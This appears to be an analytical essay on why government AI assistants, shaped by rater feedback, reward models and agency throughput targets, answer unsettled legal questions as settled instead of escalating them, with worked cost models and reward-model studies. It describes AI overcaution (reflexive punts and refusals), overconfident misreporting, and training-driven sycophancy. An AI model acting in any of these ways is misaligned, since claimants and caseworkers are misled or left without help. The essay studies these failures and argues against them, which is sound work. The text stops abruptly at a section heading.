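# How rater feedback and agency performance targets discourage government AI assistants from escalating unsettled legal questions

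## What a government AI assistant should do with an unsettled legal question

A government AI assistant is a program that answers questions about benefits, taxes, licences and other legal matters on an agency's behalf. Some assistants serve the public directly, and others help officials with their cases. The newer ones generally run on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Blank and Osofsky's *Automated Agencies* reports that the US federal government already uses automated tools to respond to millions of public inquiries about the law each year. Their *Automating Federal Agencies* describes proposals by the Trump administration to replace many agency workers with systems such as chatbots, which might soon answer parents' and students' questions about federal loans.

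Most legal questions put to a government AI assistant have an answer that a careful person could look up, but some are unsettled. A legal question is unsettled when competent lawyers who have all the facts and sources still disagree because no binding authority resolves it. Escalating a question means passing it to a person or body with the authority to settle it.

An invented case shows the difference this makes. In an imaginary US state, a worker who quits "without good cause connected with the work" gets no unemployment benefit. A warehouse packer quit after her employer moved her from days to nights, because she could find nobody to look after her son at night. She and the employer agree on all of this. Two panels of the state's unemployment appeal board have ruled on claims like hers, in opposite ways, and neither panel's rulings bind the other panel or the claims office. The full board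 could bind them all but has never taken up the point. A caseworker asks the office's AI assistant whether the packer qualifies. One possible reply is decisive:

> The claimant does not qualify. She left for childcare reasons, which are personal and so are not "good cause connected with the work". The agency should deny the claim and send the standard notice of appeal rights.

Another reply flags the problem:

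> This claim depends on a legal question that no binding authority has settled. Panel A has held that a reason for quitting is "connected with the work" when a change by the employer caused it, which would mean she qualifies. Panel B has held that the reason must lie in the job itself, which would mean she does not. Nobody disputes the facts, and a search found no ruling by the full board. Provisionally, Panel A's reading looks somewhat stronger, because the statute elsewhere treats a change of hours as a change in the work. The department's counsel can tell staff which reading to apply for now, and the full board can settle the question. You can check her wage record today, since it does not depend on the answer.

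The decisive reply is a missed escalation, meaning that it answers an unsettled question as if it were settled. It presents Panel B's reading as the law and does not mention Panel A. The reply may still turn out to be right, and it is shorter and lets the caseworker close the file in a minute. The longer reply is a grounded flag, meaning an escalation that names the open question, cites the conflicting authorities, explains why the outcome depends on that question, and names who can settle it.

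### Four reasons for not answering

Unsettled law is only one reason to hold back an answer, and the others need different remedies.

Suppose the state also requires a minimum of past earnings, and the packer's file contains no wage record. This is a missing-fact gap, where the rule is clear but nobody can decide the case until a legally relevant fact is known. The remedy is to ask her or her employer. The US veterans' benefits system has a formal step for this, the deferral, which returns a claim to an earlier stage for correction or more evidence. For *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But* (2024), Cheong, Xia and colleagues held workshops with 20 legal experts on how chatbots should respond to lay people's legal questions. Missing facts were among the experts' main worries, and many of them wanted the chatbot to ask follow-up questions, as a lawyer does at a first meeting. They treated the difficulty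 of the law as a separate matter, with tax as one example of an area where even experienced attorneys have to make judgment calls.

A question may also call for a choice of policy. Suppose the statute allows the head of the agency to waive repayment of overpaid benefits, and she has not decided when to do so. Lawyers can agree on what the statute means, but legal research can't settle when to waive repayment, because the statute leaves that decision to her.

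Finally, a question may seem unsettled only because the assistant lacks the law that settles it. If the full board had resolved the packer's question last month and the assistant's documents were two months old, the remedy would be a better search, and escalating the question to counsel would be unnecessary.

Whether a question is open depends on the state of the legal sources, and a model's confidence is at best indirect evidence about that. The assistant should therefore not treat all of these as low confidence and refer any question that falls below some threshold. With such a rule, it might refer a question about an obscure rule that any specialist could look up, yet answer the packer's claim with high confidence because most of its training text happens to follow Panel B.

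### Prediction and authority

Suppose the assistant is excellent at forecasting and gives Panel B's reading a 90 percent chance of winning before the full board. Counsel would want to know that, but the forecast doesn't give the caseworker or the assistant any more power to settle the point. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, trace the authority of legal rules to the processes and institutions that produce them, which a political community recognises as legitimate. People who disagree about what is right can often still turn to a formal process for deciding what is lawful, and an accurate forecast of the result does not replace that process. Relying on the forecast also carries a practical risk. If the office denies every claim that depends on this point, there is a one-in-ten chance that it has wrongly refused all of them.

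The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) makes the same distinction. Under the rules in its *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025), the director of a field office may give a taxpayer a written determination only if a statute, treaty, regulation, published ruling or court decision that the agency accepts specifically answers the question. Otherwise, the director must forward the request to an Associate office, one of the specialist offices of the agency's Chief Counsel, and the taxpayer learns of the referral. The Associate office may rule even when the answer "does not seem reasonably certain", if a ruling would best serve tax administration. Expertise is surely part of the reason for the difference, but the limit applies to field directors however much tax law they know.

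A different route, called technical advice, serves officials who meet an unclear point while they examine a return or hear an appeal within the agency. It works roughly like this:

1. The field office asks its own local counsel for help and a recommendation, and a director approves the request in writing.
2. The field office, its counsel and the Associate office hold a conference to agree on the scope of the question and the facts it needs. The taxpayer may take part.
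3. The field office submits a memorandum with the facts, the issues, the applicable law and the arguments of both sides. Each side should comment on authority that goes against it. If a party finds none, the memorandum should record that.
4. The Associate office replies with its conclusions and reasoning, and the field office must then process the case on that basis, although the agency's appeals office keeps some power to settle.

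Step 3 requires nearly everything in the definition of a grounded flag. The IRS also tries to prevent needless escalation. It refuses technical advice on frivolous issues and generally will not issue "comfort" rulings, its term for letters confirming a point that published authority already covers clearly.

Some bodies can settle a question more fully than others. Technical advice governs the case that prompted it, and other taxpayers may not rely on it. In the packer's state, counsel could instruct all claims staff to follow Panel A for now, which would make the office consistent without binding either panel. The full board could bind the panels, a higher court could overrule the board, and the legislature could rewrite the phrase.

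Caseworkers decide doubtful points every day, and a benefits office could grind to a halt if they stopped. British benefits law deals with this by authorising interim answers in some cases and providing for their correction. When a point of law is under appeal in another claimant's case, a decision maker may postpone the decision. *When a 'test case' is pending*, from the UK charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), explains that the decision maker may instead decide at once as though the appeal had gone against the claimant, but must revise the decision if the appeal succeeds. Stevens's *Right to reside* describes one example of postponement, in which officials put universal credit decisions on hold while the government appealed to the UK Supreme Court in Fratila, which was decided on 1 December 2021.

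Claimants may lose money by waiting, though. CPAG warns that when the decision follows the test case, any arrears go back only to the date of the test-case ruling. Formal rulings also take work. The IRS estimates that the paperwork under its procedure for letter rulings and determination letters takes an average of 80 hours per respondent, which would be far too much for a few weeks of unemployment benefit. These drawbacks are a reason for the assistant to include a provisional analysis when it flags a question, and to identify the work that can go ahead.

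The packer can always appeal, but she has to know that an appeal is worth her time, and she can't learn from a flat denial that a panel has already accepted her argument.

### The range of replies

Between the two replies to the caseworker, and beyond them, lie several others.

| Reply | What the caseworker reads in the packer's case |
|---|---|
| Unmarked answer | "She does not qualify." |
| Answer with a caveat | "She probably does not qualify, but this is not legal advice." |
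| Grounded flag with provisional analysis | Both panels' readings, why they decide this claim, a tentative view and who can rule |
| Reflexive punt | "Eligibility can be complex. Please consult the legal department." |
| Refusal | "This assistant cannot help with legal questions." |

A reflexive punt is a referral or disclaimer given without showing that the question is open or that it matters to the case. The assistant could attach the same sentence to any question, so the caseworker learns nothing from it, even though it looks cautious. The standard caveat has the same weakness. The right reply depends on the question. If the full board had ruled, the unmarked answer would be the best one in the table, preferably with a citation.

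The experts Cheong and colleagues consulted favoured the middle of a similar range. They voted on seven strategies, from a bare content warning to recommending specific actions. The content warning got no votes, and recommending specific actions got few. Most votes went to supplying relevant information and helping the user work through the question. The workshops took place in August 2023 and concerned lay users of general chatbots, so they are weak evidence about what a caseworker needs from a present-day system. A caseworker has to issue a decision and needs more than a list of statutes to do so.

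The experts' distinction between information and opinion is also hard to apply to open questions. They defined information as identifying the issue and stating the rule, and opinion as applying the rule to the facts and drawing a conclusion. In the packer's case the disagreement is about the rule, so an assistant that only states the rule has already sided with one panel. US officials seem to rely on the same distinction. Blank and Osofsky interviewed agency officials about automated guidance in a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Their article *Redesigning Automated Legal Guidance* (The Regulatory Review, 2022) reports that the officials worried little about people relying on the guidance, partly because they regarded it as mere "information" and not a source of law. But an informal answer may not protect a person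 who relies on it. The IRS, for example, does not consider itself bound by its employees' oral guidance when it later examines the return.

### How ratings and targets could shape the reply

A model trained only to continue text is not yet a dependable assistant, so developers train it further on judgments of its replies. Kolt and colleagues describe the usual method as a combination of human and AI-generated feedback, which measures outputs against specifications that developers typically write (and that can themselves be ambiguous). In the simplest version, a preference rater compares two replies to the same question and picks the better one. The rater may be a person or a model standing in for one. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies raters prefer by giving each reply a score *r*. A common formula links the scores to the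 choices:

P(rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores mean that raters are equally likely to prefer either reply. If raters picked the decisive reply to the caseworker seven times in ten, the fitted gap between the scores would be ln(7/3), or about 0.85, in its favour. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its replies earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If that penalty is weak, the assistant can end up giving the decisive reply almost every time, even though raters chose it only seven times in ten. The score alone does not show whether raters preferred that reply for its accuracy, its brevity or its confident tone.

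Developers also use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria with points that a person or a model uses to grade an answer. The wording of the criteria strongly affects which replies score well. Points for "states clearly whether the claimant qualifies" would go only to a decisive reply, while a reply that flags the legal question as unsettled would earn the points for "identifies conflicting authority."

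An agency's performance targets could affect how an assistant handles unsettled questions in several ways. Many agencies have throughput targets for cases closed, time per case or backlog size. Caseworkers under such a target might be the people who rate the assistant's replies. A contractor might add "resolves the query without referral" to the rubric, or use case closure directly as a reward. No known study has traced the effect of an agency's target through training to the replies caseworkers see, and the tax and benefits procedures above are relevant only to what a good reply would be. Targets might also have an effect without training. Managers who pilot two assistants and keep the one with fewer referrals have selected for decisiveness, whatever the developer's raters preferred.

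## What the incentives predict: a decision model

Ratings and throughput targets change what an assistant, or the people who build and run it, can gain or lose by escalating a question. A simple cost model shows how large this effect could be. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) models a program that makes a yes-or-no prediction and then either acts on it or hands the decision to a person. Handing it over costs c_l, the labour of the person who then decides. Acting costs nothing if the prediction is right and a larger amount, c_w, if it is wrong.

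### The escalation threshold

Let p be the program's chance of being right. The rule for escalating follows in four steps:

1. Escalating costs c_l, whatever the right answer turns out to be.
2. Acting goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so it costs (1 − p) × c_w on average.
3. Escalating is therefore cheaper when c_l < (1 − p) × c_w.
4. Dividing by c_w and rearranging gives p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

Suppose that in the packer's benefits office a wrong decision causes a loss of 10 units, counting both the claimant's hardship and the work of correcting it, and a question to counsel causes a loss of 2. The threshold is then 0.8. If the assistant has a 70 percent chance of being right, answering has an expected loss of 3 units, so it should escalate. At 90 percent, the expected loss from answering is 1 unit, so it should answer. These values and the calculations below that build on them are illustrative,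 and none comes from a measurement of a real office.

The rule works only if the program's estimate of p is accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant error in the estimate moves the effective threshold by the same amount. An assistant that overrates itself by 0.1 would escalate only when its true chance was below 0.7. (The thresholds they measured in real models varied widely, and a model's size did not predict its threshold.)

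The rule also assumes that whoever receives the question always answers it correctly. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops that assumption for a small model that can hand its work to a stronger one. If the stronger model is right with probability q, the threshold at the end of the small model's work is q − c_l/c_w, in the notation used here. With q = 0.9, the benefits office's threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.7, because a fallible second opinion is worth less. Shaikh also points out that continuing has value because the next step may produce evidence that removes the need to escalate. For a legal assistant, the obvious next step is another search for a ruling by the full board.

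### Grading that counts only correct answers

Developers train and select models on scores that may not reflect how a model's answers affect the office using it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines the most common way of grading language models, which gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average. Abstaining scores zero, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero.

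Kalai and colleagues prove this for any beliefs the model might have about the answer key. Every key of this kind marks at least one substantive answer as correct, so at least one answer must have some chance of earning the point, and even a tiny chance is better than a certain zero. The threshold formula gives the same result. A wrong answer and an abstention each lose one point relative to full marks, so c_l equals c_w, the threshold is 1 − 1 = 0, and escalation is never worthwhile.

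Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale suggests that admitting ignorance could still score below a fair answer with invented details.

These benchmarks rarely concern benefits law, but developers use them to help decide which models and techniques to keep. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work, tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a factual question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they conflicted. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the safeguard lowered accuracy from 49 to 42 percent. But when each wrong answer lost a point, it raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a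 developer who ranked versions by accuracy alone would have rejected a safeguard that reduced errors.

A count of closed cases is an even cruder measure than accuracy-only grading, because it gives wrong answers the same full credit as right ones.

### A charge on every open case

One way to represent a throughput target is to add a charge, L, for each case that escalation leaves unresolved. The charge might come from a manager's quota, a contractor's fee per resolved query or a line in a rubric. It is an extension of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's model, which has no such term. Escalating now costs c_l + L, so the threshold becomes:

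1 − (c_l + L)/c_w

With L = 5, the benefits office's threshold drops from 0.8 to 1 − 7/10 = 0.3. An assistant with an even chance of being right now answers, because answering costs 5 on average and escalating costs 7. The charge does not change the real costs, which are still 5 for answering and 2 for escalating. Once L reaches 8, the threshold is zero and the assistant never escalates.

If the assistant faces 100 difficult questions and its chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then without the charge it escalates 80 of them and gets about 2 of the remaining 20 wrong. With a charge of 5, it escalates only 30 and gets about 24 or 25 of the remaining 70 wrong. The real loss rises from 180 units to about 305, while the office's weekly report shows 50 fewer open cases.

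The office may also notice only some of its errors. If half of the people it wrongly refuses never appeal, and only appeals show up in its budget, then a wrong decision costs the office 5 units, although the total cost to everyone is 10. That alone lowers the threshold to 0.6, and adding the charge of 5 takes it below zero.

A constant overestimate of p shifts the threshold by the amount of the overestimate, so a charge of L has exactly the same effect as overestimating p by L/c_w. In this example, a perfectly calibrated assistant under a target behaves like one that overestimates p by 0.5. Counting escalations can't distinguish the two problems, which need different fixes. Better calibration wouldn't remove the charge, and relaxing the target wouldn't correct an assistant's overconfidence.

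Some of L may be justified, though. If waiting harms a claimant by 3 units, the total burden of escalating is 5 units and the right threshold is 0.5. A target distorts the decision only to the extent that its penalty differs from the harm delay causes.

### How training enlarges a mild preference

Raters can also discourage escalation without anyone setting a target. Suppose they choose the decisive reply over a grounded flag 60 percent of the time, a fairly mild preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which converts choices into scores, the decisive reply then scores ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405, higher than the flag.

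In the training step that follows, the penalty for moving away from the original model is usually β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the assistant's replies have shifted. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this step and give its exact solution. For two kinds of reply, and with β as the strength of the penalty, it comes down to:

new odds of a decisive reply = old odds × e^(score gap/β)

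If the original model flags half the time, its odds against flagging are 1 to 1. With β = 0.1, the new odds are e^4.05, or about 58 to 1, and the flag rate falls to about 1.7 percent. With β = 0.5, the new odds are 2.25 to 1, and the flag rate falls only to about 31 percent. The original flag rate also makes a large difference, as the same calculation shows for models that start with a higher one.

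| Flag rate before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 31% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 86% | 80% | 13% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 63% |

In the first row, a penalty strength of 1 reproduces the raters' 60 to 40 split, and weaker penalties exaggerate it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the same general point, that a small gap in reward can shift a lot of probability when optimization is strong. Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem in principle. Direct preference optimization trains directly on the raters' choices, but *FestDPO* (2026) restates the known result that, under the Bradley-Terry model, it has the same optimum as training with a reward model.

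Another common method, best-of-N, leaves the model unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of N draft replies. Here the size of the gap may not matter. If every decisive draft scores even slightly above every flag, the method picks a flag only when all the drafts are flags. With four drafts, that happens about 6 percent of the time for a model that flags in half its drafts.

Shapira and colleagues also tested the mechanism on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N replies, made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. This is decent evidence that behaviour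 moves toward the kind of reply with the higher average score. They did not measure how raters score flags on open legal questions, and measured preferences about expressed doubt are a separate matter.

The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly and that training reaches its ideal solution. Real training stops earlier and uses imperfect reward models, which could make the shift smaller or larger. The value of β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

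Training can favour flags even when raters prefer decisive replies in most comparisons. Suppose that in nine out of ten comparisons on one question, raters choose the decisive reply 60 percent of the time. In the tenth, the decisive reply cites a repealed statute, and they choose the flag 99 percent of the time. The average log-odds of choosing the decisive reply is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09, which slightly favours flags. Shapira and colleagues show that, when the reward model fits the raters' choices, this average determines which kind of reply gains under light training. A small share of comparisons in which raters almost always reject a serious legal mistake could therefore outweigh a mild preference for confident answers in the rest.

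The mechanism is symmetrical, so it also amplifies a mild preference for caution among raters. If they choose a reflexive deferral over a good answer 60 percent of the time, the same training at β = 0.1 produces an assistant that defers in about 98 percent of replies.

Targets may also bias the ratings. If caseworkers with a quota rate the replies, they may all favour whatever closes a file. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that averaging ratings doesn't remove a bias caused by conditions that push raters' judgments in a common direction, whereas independent errors tend to cancel out. Hiring more raters under the same quota would then give a more precise estimate of the wrong preference. They present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and they address stress and distress rather than quotas, so applying their argument to caseworkers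 is conjecture.

### Measured and unmeasured work

The threshold model takes the assistant's ability to spot an open question as given, but a developer has to build that ability by indexing the appeal panels' rulings, checking whether the search tool finds conflicts between them, and correcting the tool when it misses any. None of this work counts toward a throughput target.

Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom's 1991 paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* is the standard economic treatment of such problems. They consider a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure much better than others. When the tasks compete for the worker's time, a larger reward for the measured task means the worker gives up more for each hour spent on the unmeasured one, and so spends less time on it. Teachers who earn bonuses for test scores, for instance, may spend less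 time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

A contractor working on the benefits assistant might face the same choice. Suppose an hour spent on speed closes three more cases, each worth one unit to the public and one unit in fees. An hour spent on detecting conflicts between panels prevents errors that would do the public 10 units of harm, but earns no fee. The contractor has a reason to spend every hour on speed, and a higher fee per case would strengthen that reason.

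Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that an employer may do better by weakening the reward for the measured task, or even by paying a flat wage. Their argument assumes that people will do some work without a bonus. A caseworker on a flat salary may look up the second panel's rulings because she cares about getting the claim right, and a quota could lead her to skip that step.

A trained model has no professional pride in this sense. The nearest equivalent is probably its habits from before preference training, which a strong KL penalty helps to preserve. Weak incentives would therefore preserve flagging only in a model that already flagged well before that training, as the bottom row of the table suggests.

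### No right answer yet

So far p has been the chance of giving the right answer, but an unsettled question has no authoritative right answer when the rater scores the reply. The full board may not take up the packer's question for years. A rater can immediately see the drawbacks of a flag, which are a longer reply and a file that stays open. The rater can't yet see the expected loss from an error, (1 − p) × c_w, and a rater who leaves it out has no reason to prefer escalation.

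The argument about accuracy-only grading also changes. Kalai and colleagues' proof requires an answer key that marks some substantive answer as correct. A flat denial earns full marks if whoever writes the key follows Panel B, but if they record the point as unsettled, the grounded flag is the correct answer and earns full marks even under all-or-nothing grading. The effect of such grading on open questions therefore depends on whether the person writing the key noticed that they were open.

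DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju avoid the difficulty by treating a recorded human decision, such as whether a lender approved a loan, as the correct answer. This is reasonable for their purpose but risky for legal work. If the packer's office has usually followed Panel B, a denial would count as correct based on its old files, and an assistant could score very well by repeating the office's habit. In a side test on driverless-car dilemmas with no objectively correct answer, the models escalated in 68 to 100 percent of cases. But those cases were obviously dilemmas, while the packer's claim looks like any other eligibility question.

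One possible fix is to redefine p as the chance that the full board will adopt the assistant's reading. If that chance is 90 percent for Panel B's reading, p exceeds the 0.8 threshold and the formula favors denying the claim. But this calculation considers only one claim, and an open legal question usually affects many.

Suppose 100 pending claims depend on the same unsettled legal question. One referral, counted as a loss of 2 units, could resolve it for all of them. Answering without a referral has a one-in-ten chance of getting all 100 wrong, for an average loss of 100 units. The confidence needed to answer without a referral rises to 1 − 2/(100 × 10) = 0.998. The assistant's confidence is only 0.9, so it should escalate.

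A throughput target removes most of this advantage because it penalizes each open case separately. With L = 5, the total loss from escalating is 2 + (100 × 5) = 502 units, and the threshold falls to about 0.5. But the real harm from delay also adds up case by case. If each claimant loses 3 units by waiting, the threshold is about 0.7, and on these numbers deciding the claims now on Panel B's reading is better than holding them all.

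The formula compares answering with escalating as if both were open to the assistant, but no version of p can give the assistant authority it lacks. An IRS field director, for example, has no power to rule on an open point, however confident the director is. Questions of authority therefore come first, because they determine which actions are available. The formula can then help choose among those actions. If counsel has told staff to follow Panel B for now, the assistant can recommend a denial on that basis and mention the conflict. If nobody has given such an instruction, a strong forecast is a reason to put Panel B's reading first in the provisional analysis, but the assistant still may not present that reading as settled law.

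For similar reasons, Shaikh's q describes the full board poorly. It measures how often a reviewer reaches an answer that was already correct before the review, but the board's ruling becomes the answer for the claims office.

### The case for deciding

The most immediate reason to want an assistant that answers is that delay hurts people. The packer has rent to pay, and a claim on hold gives her neither money nor a decision to appeal, so a prompt refusal may serve her better than a careful referral. It may also serve other claimants, because an appeal could finally bring the question before the full board. On this view, a throughput target is a rough way of making officials take seriously the harm that delay does to claimants.

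The harm from delay is a good reason not to hold claims, but a weaker reason not to flag them. The assistant can write a grounded flag in seconds, and the caseworker can still decide the claim that afternoon on a provisional reading if the office's rules allow it. The British test-case rule described by CPAG permits something close to this. A decision that mentions Panel A also gives the packer a much better idea of whether to appeal. Delay would justify leaving out the conflict only if mentioning it stopped the office from deciding the claim, which may happen where staff have no authority to make interim decisions.

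Officials also often have to act on imperfect law. Statutes use words like "good cause" because legislators cannot foresee every situation, and agencies employ caseworkers partly to apply such words with judgment. Competent lawyers could find something to dispute in many files. An assistant that flagged every arguable point would undo the delegation the office depends on, and counsel would soon stop reading the flags. This is a strong argument against needless escalation and a good reason to require that each flag show why the outcome depends on the open question.

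It applies less well to a point on which two appeal panels have disagreed. The caseworker holds delegated power and answers to a supervisor for how she uses it. An assistant that advises her does not need that power, because it can explain the disagreement and leave the decision to her. If an assistant decided claims by itself, it would need its own power and would have only what the law gave it.

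If fifty caseworkers guess independently, their inconsistent decisions may eventually reveal the disagreement. One assistant that follows Panel B in every case has the benefit of treating like cases alike, but it also removes the inconsistency that could have revealed the disagreement.

The most principled version of the case comes from the duties of judges. Many legal systems require judges to decide cases even when the law is unclear. Under Article 4 of the French Civil Code, for example, a judge who refuses to rule on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient can be prosecuted for denial of justice. The parties have nowhere else to go, and without a judgment the stronger one may get its way. A claimant facing a benefits agency is in much the same position, and telling her that the law is unclear doesn't help her.

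But a judge has the authority to settle the dispute between the parties. She hears both of them, gives reasons, and usually answers to a higher court. An assistant has none of this standing, and it can normally send the question elsewhere. The duty to decide extends to the agency as a whole, so someone there must decide the packer's claim. An outright refusal fails that duty, and so does automatically referring the question to an unnamed legal department. Even a well-written grounded flag fails it if the question ends up in a queue that nobody reads. In an office like that, the claimant may well be better off with an assistant that guesses.

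## Studies of raters and reward models: is expressed doubt penalized?

The amplification arithmetic assumed that raters choose the decisive reply 60 percent of the time. Researchers have measured several related preferences, mostly with trivia and general-knowledge questions. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined both a reward model and the rating data behind it. They looked for weakeners, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and strengtheners, such as "I'm 100% certain it's", and counted statements with neither as plain.

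Researchers tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on 183 question-and-answer pairs about capital cities, using 30 common phrasings. Plain statements had a mean score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for answers with phrases expressing certainty and −1.86 for answers with phrases expressing doubt. The 5.89-point gap between a plain reply and a doubtful one, each with the average score for its type, implies that raters would choose the plain reply more than 99 times in 100.

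The raters' actual choices were far less lopsided. Weakeners appeared in 5.02 percent of rejected texts and 4.47 percent of chosen ones, and strengtheners in 2.95 percent and 2.72 percent. In pairwise comparisons, raters chose weakened texts 9 percent less often than plain ones and 8 percent less often than strengthened ones. They also preferred plain texts to strengthened ones by about 9 percent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt but not toward certainty. Since both kinds of altered text did about equally badly against plain ones, the evidence for a specific dislike of doubt is the 8 percent gap between weakened and strengthened texts.

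A 9 percent difference corresponds to a score gap of less than 0.2, while the reward model's gap was 5.89. Some of this contrast arises because texts in the rating data differed in many ways besides their hedges, which dilutes the effect of any one phrase, while the test on capital cities varied little besides the hedges.

Whether raters like certainty or dislike doubt matters for a flag. If they rewarded certainty as such, any reply that left the outcome open would start at a disadvantage. A dislike of doubt is easier to work around, because much of a grounded flag can be worded with certainty, including "No binding authority has settled this question" and an account of what each appeal panel has held. The only obvious weakener in the flag on the packer's claim is the provisional view that Panel A's reading "looks somewhat stronger". An assistant can avoid phrases like "I'm not sure" if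 raters object to them, but better wording won't help if raters object to not getting an answer. Zhou and colleagues counted phrases, so their data can't separate an objection to the wording from an objection to the missing answer.

### Reward models and stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models with numbers instead of phrases. They took pairs of better and worse replies from RewardBench, a public test set, and ended each reply with a confidence score that was either high (a random number from 7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The models consistently favoured a reply with a high score over the same reply with a low one, even when the reply was the worse of its pair. When the better reply had a low score and the worse one a high score, the models picked the worse reply much more often than they had without scores.

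This design has no neutral version of each reply, so it can't show whether the models reward confidence or penalize doubt. Leng and colleagues note that the usual training sets for reward models generally contain no stated confidence scores, so the models probably extrapolated the bias from something else in the data rather than learning it from raters' reactions to such scores.

To correct this, they trained the reward model further on examples that ranked high confidence above low confidence for good replies, and the reverse for bad ones. Afterwards, the model scored bad replies higher when they expressed low confidence. On unsettled law, this remedy has the same weakness as an answer key. If the rater has never heard of Panel A, the correction would teach the reward model to favour a confident denial.

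Reward models released since then still penalize hedging. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. They argue that a sound reward model should rank an unhedged correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and an unhedged wrong one last. None of the five models they tested followed this order. On average, the models chose the correct answer over an unhedged wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often when the correct answer was hedged. The OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used, listed below as DeBERTa, had the smallest penalty for hedging of the five.

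| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Pairs in which a hedged wrong answer beats a flat one | Change in accuracy when the correct answer is long (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 37.6% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 2.9% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 6.1% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 28.3% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 2.4% | −7.5 |

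The first column of figures averages all four question sets. The second comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and the last from school mathematics problems. Skywork-Llama-8B led a public ranking of reward models when Fein and colleagues wrote their paper, yet on MMLU it chose a hedged correct answer over an unhedged wrong one only 46.3 percent of the time. There was at least one exception to the penalty, on a set of questions with plausible wrong answers, where the AllenAI model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer in 62.6 percent of pairs.

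Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty by finding a direction in each model's internal representation that separated hedged from flat replies and subtracting it. The average penalty then lay between −3.6 and 1.8 points, while mean accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1 percent. The success of such a simple correction suggests that the models were reacting largely to surface wording. This is mildly encouraging for a flag that describes the state of the law without mentioning the assistant's own doubts. But the hedge in the experiment included no reason or citation, so it resembled the standard caveat more than a grounded flag. Every question also had a known answer, so the flat correct reply should have scored higher.

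A flag's length could also count against it, as the last column of the table suggests. Fein and colleagues compared correct solutions averaging 171 words with padded versions averaging 477. The older DeBERTa model strongly favoured the padded versions, but the four newer models chose the correct solution less often when it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove an earlier bias toward long replies, and apparently overcorrected. A reward model that penalises length might mark down a flag for including a second panel's ruling, even though the ruling isn't padding.

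### A preference for vague answers

Reward models penalize vagueness less. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to produce pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature. In the pairs testing vagueness, one reply made many broad claims and the other made a few specific ones. On the benefits of exercise, for instance, the vague reply might mention better health and well-being, and the specific one the effect of losing visceral fat on diabetes risk.

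Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness with 100 questions about research on language processing. Three people judged each pair of replies, and the majority decided. The four reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs and favoured the vague reply much more often than people did. Three commercial models acting as graders (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) showed the same tendency. The researchers suggest that vague claims may escape criticism because they are harder to prove false.

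A reflexive referral, such as "Eligibility can be complex. Please consult the legal department," has the same advantage because it contains no admission of doubt and nothing a rater could refute. If both biases carry over to legal answers, a reward model could penalize an assistant for saying "I'm not sure" but not for being vague. This is an inference, because the vague replies in the experiment were attempts at an answer, and none of the comparisons involved a referral.

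The study also found that a reward model's choices can differ from those of the people it is supposed to imitate. Across the five features tested (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), a feature's presence had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices on the same kind of pairs. A reward model's penalty for hedging is therefore only weak evidence that raters dislike it, and training may penalize doubt even if raters tolerate it. The bias is correctable, since disagreement with people on vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points after further training on examples in which the vague reply loses.

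### How people respond to uncertain advice

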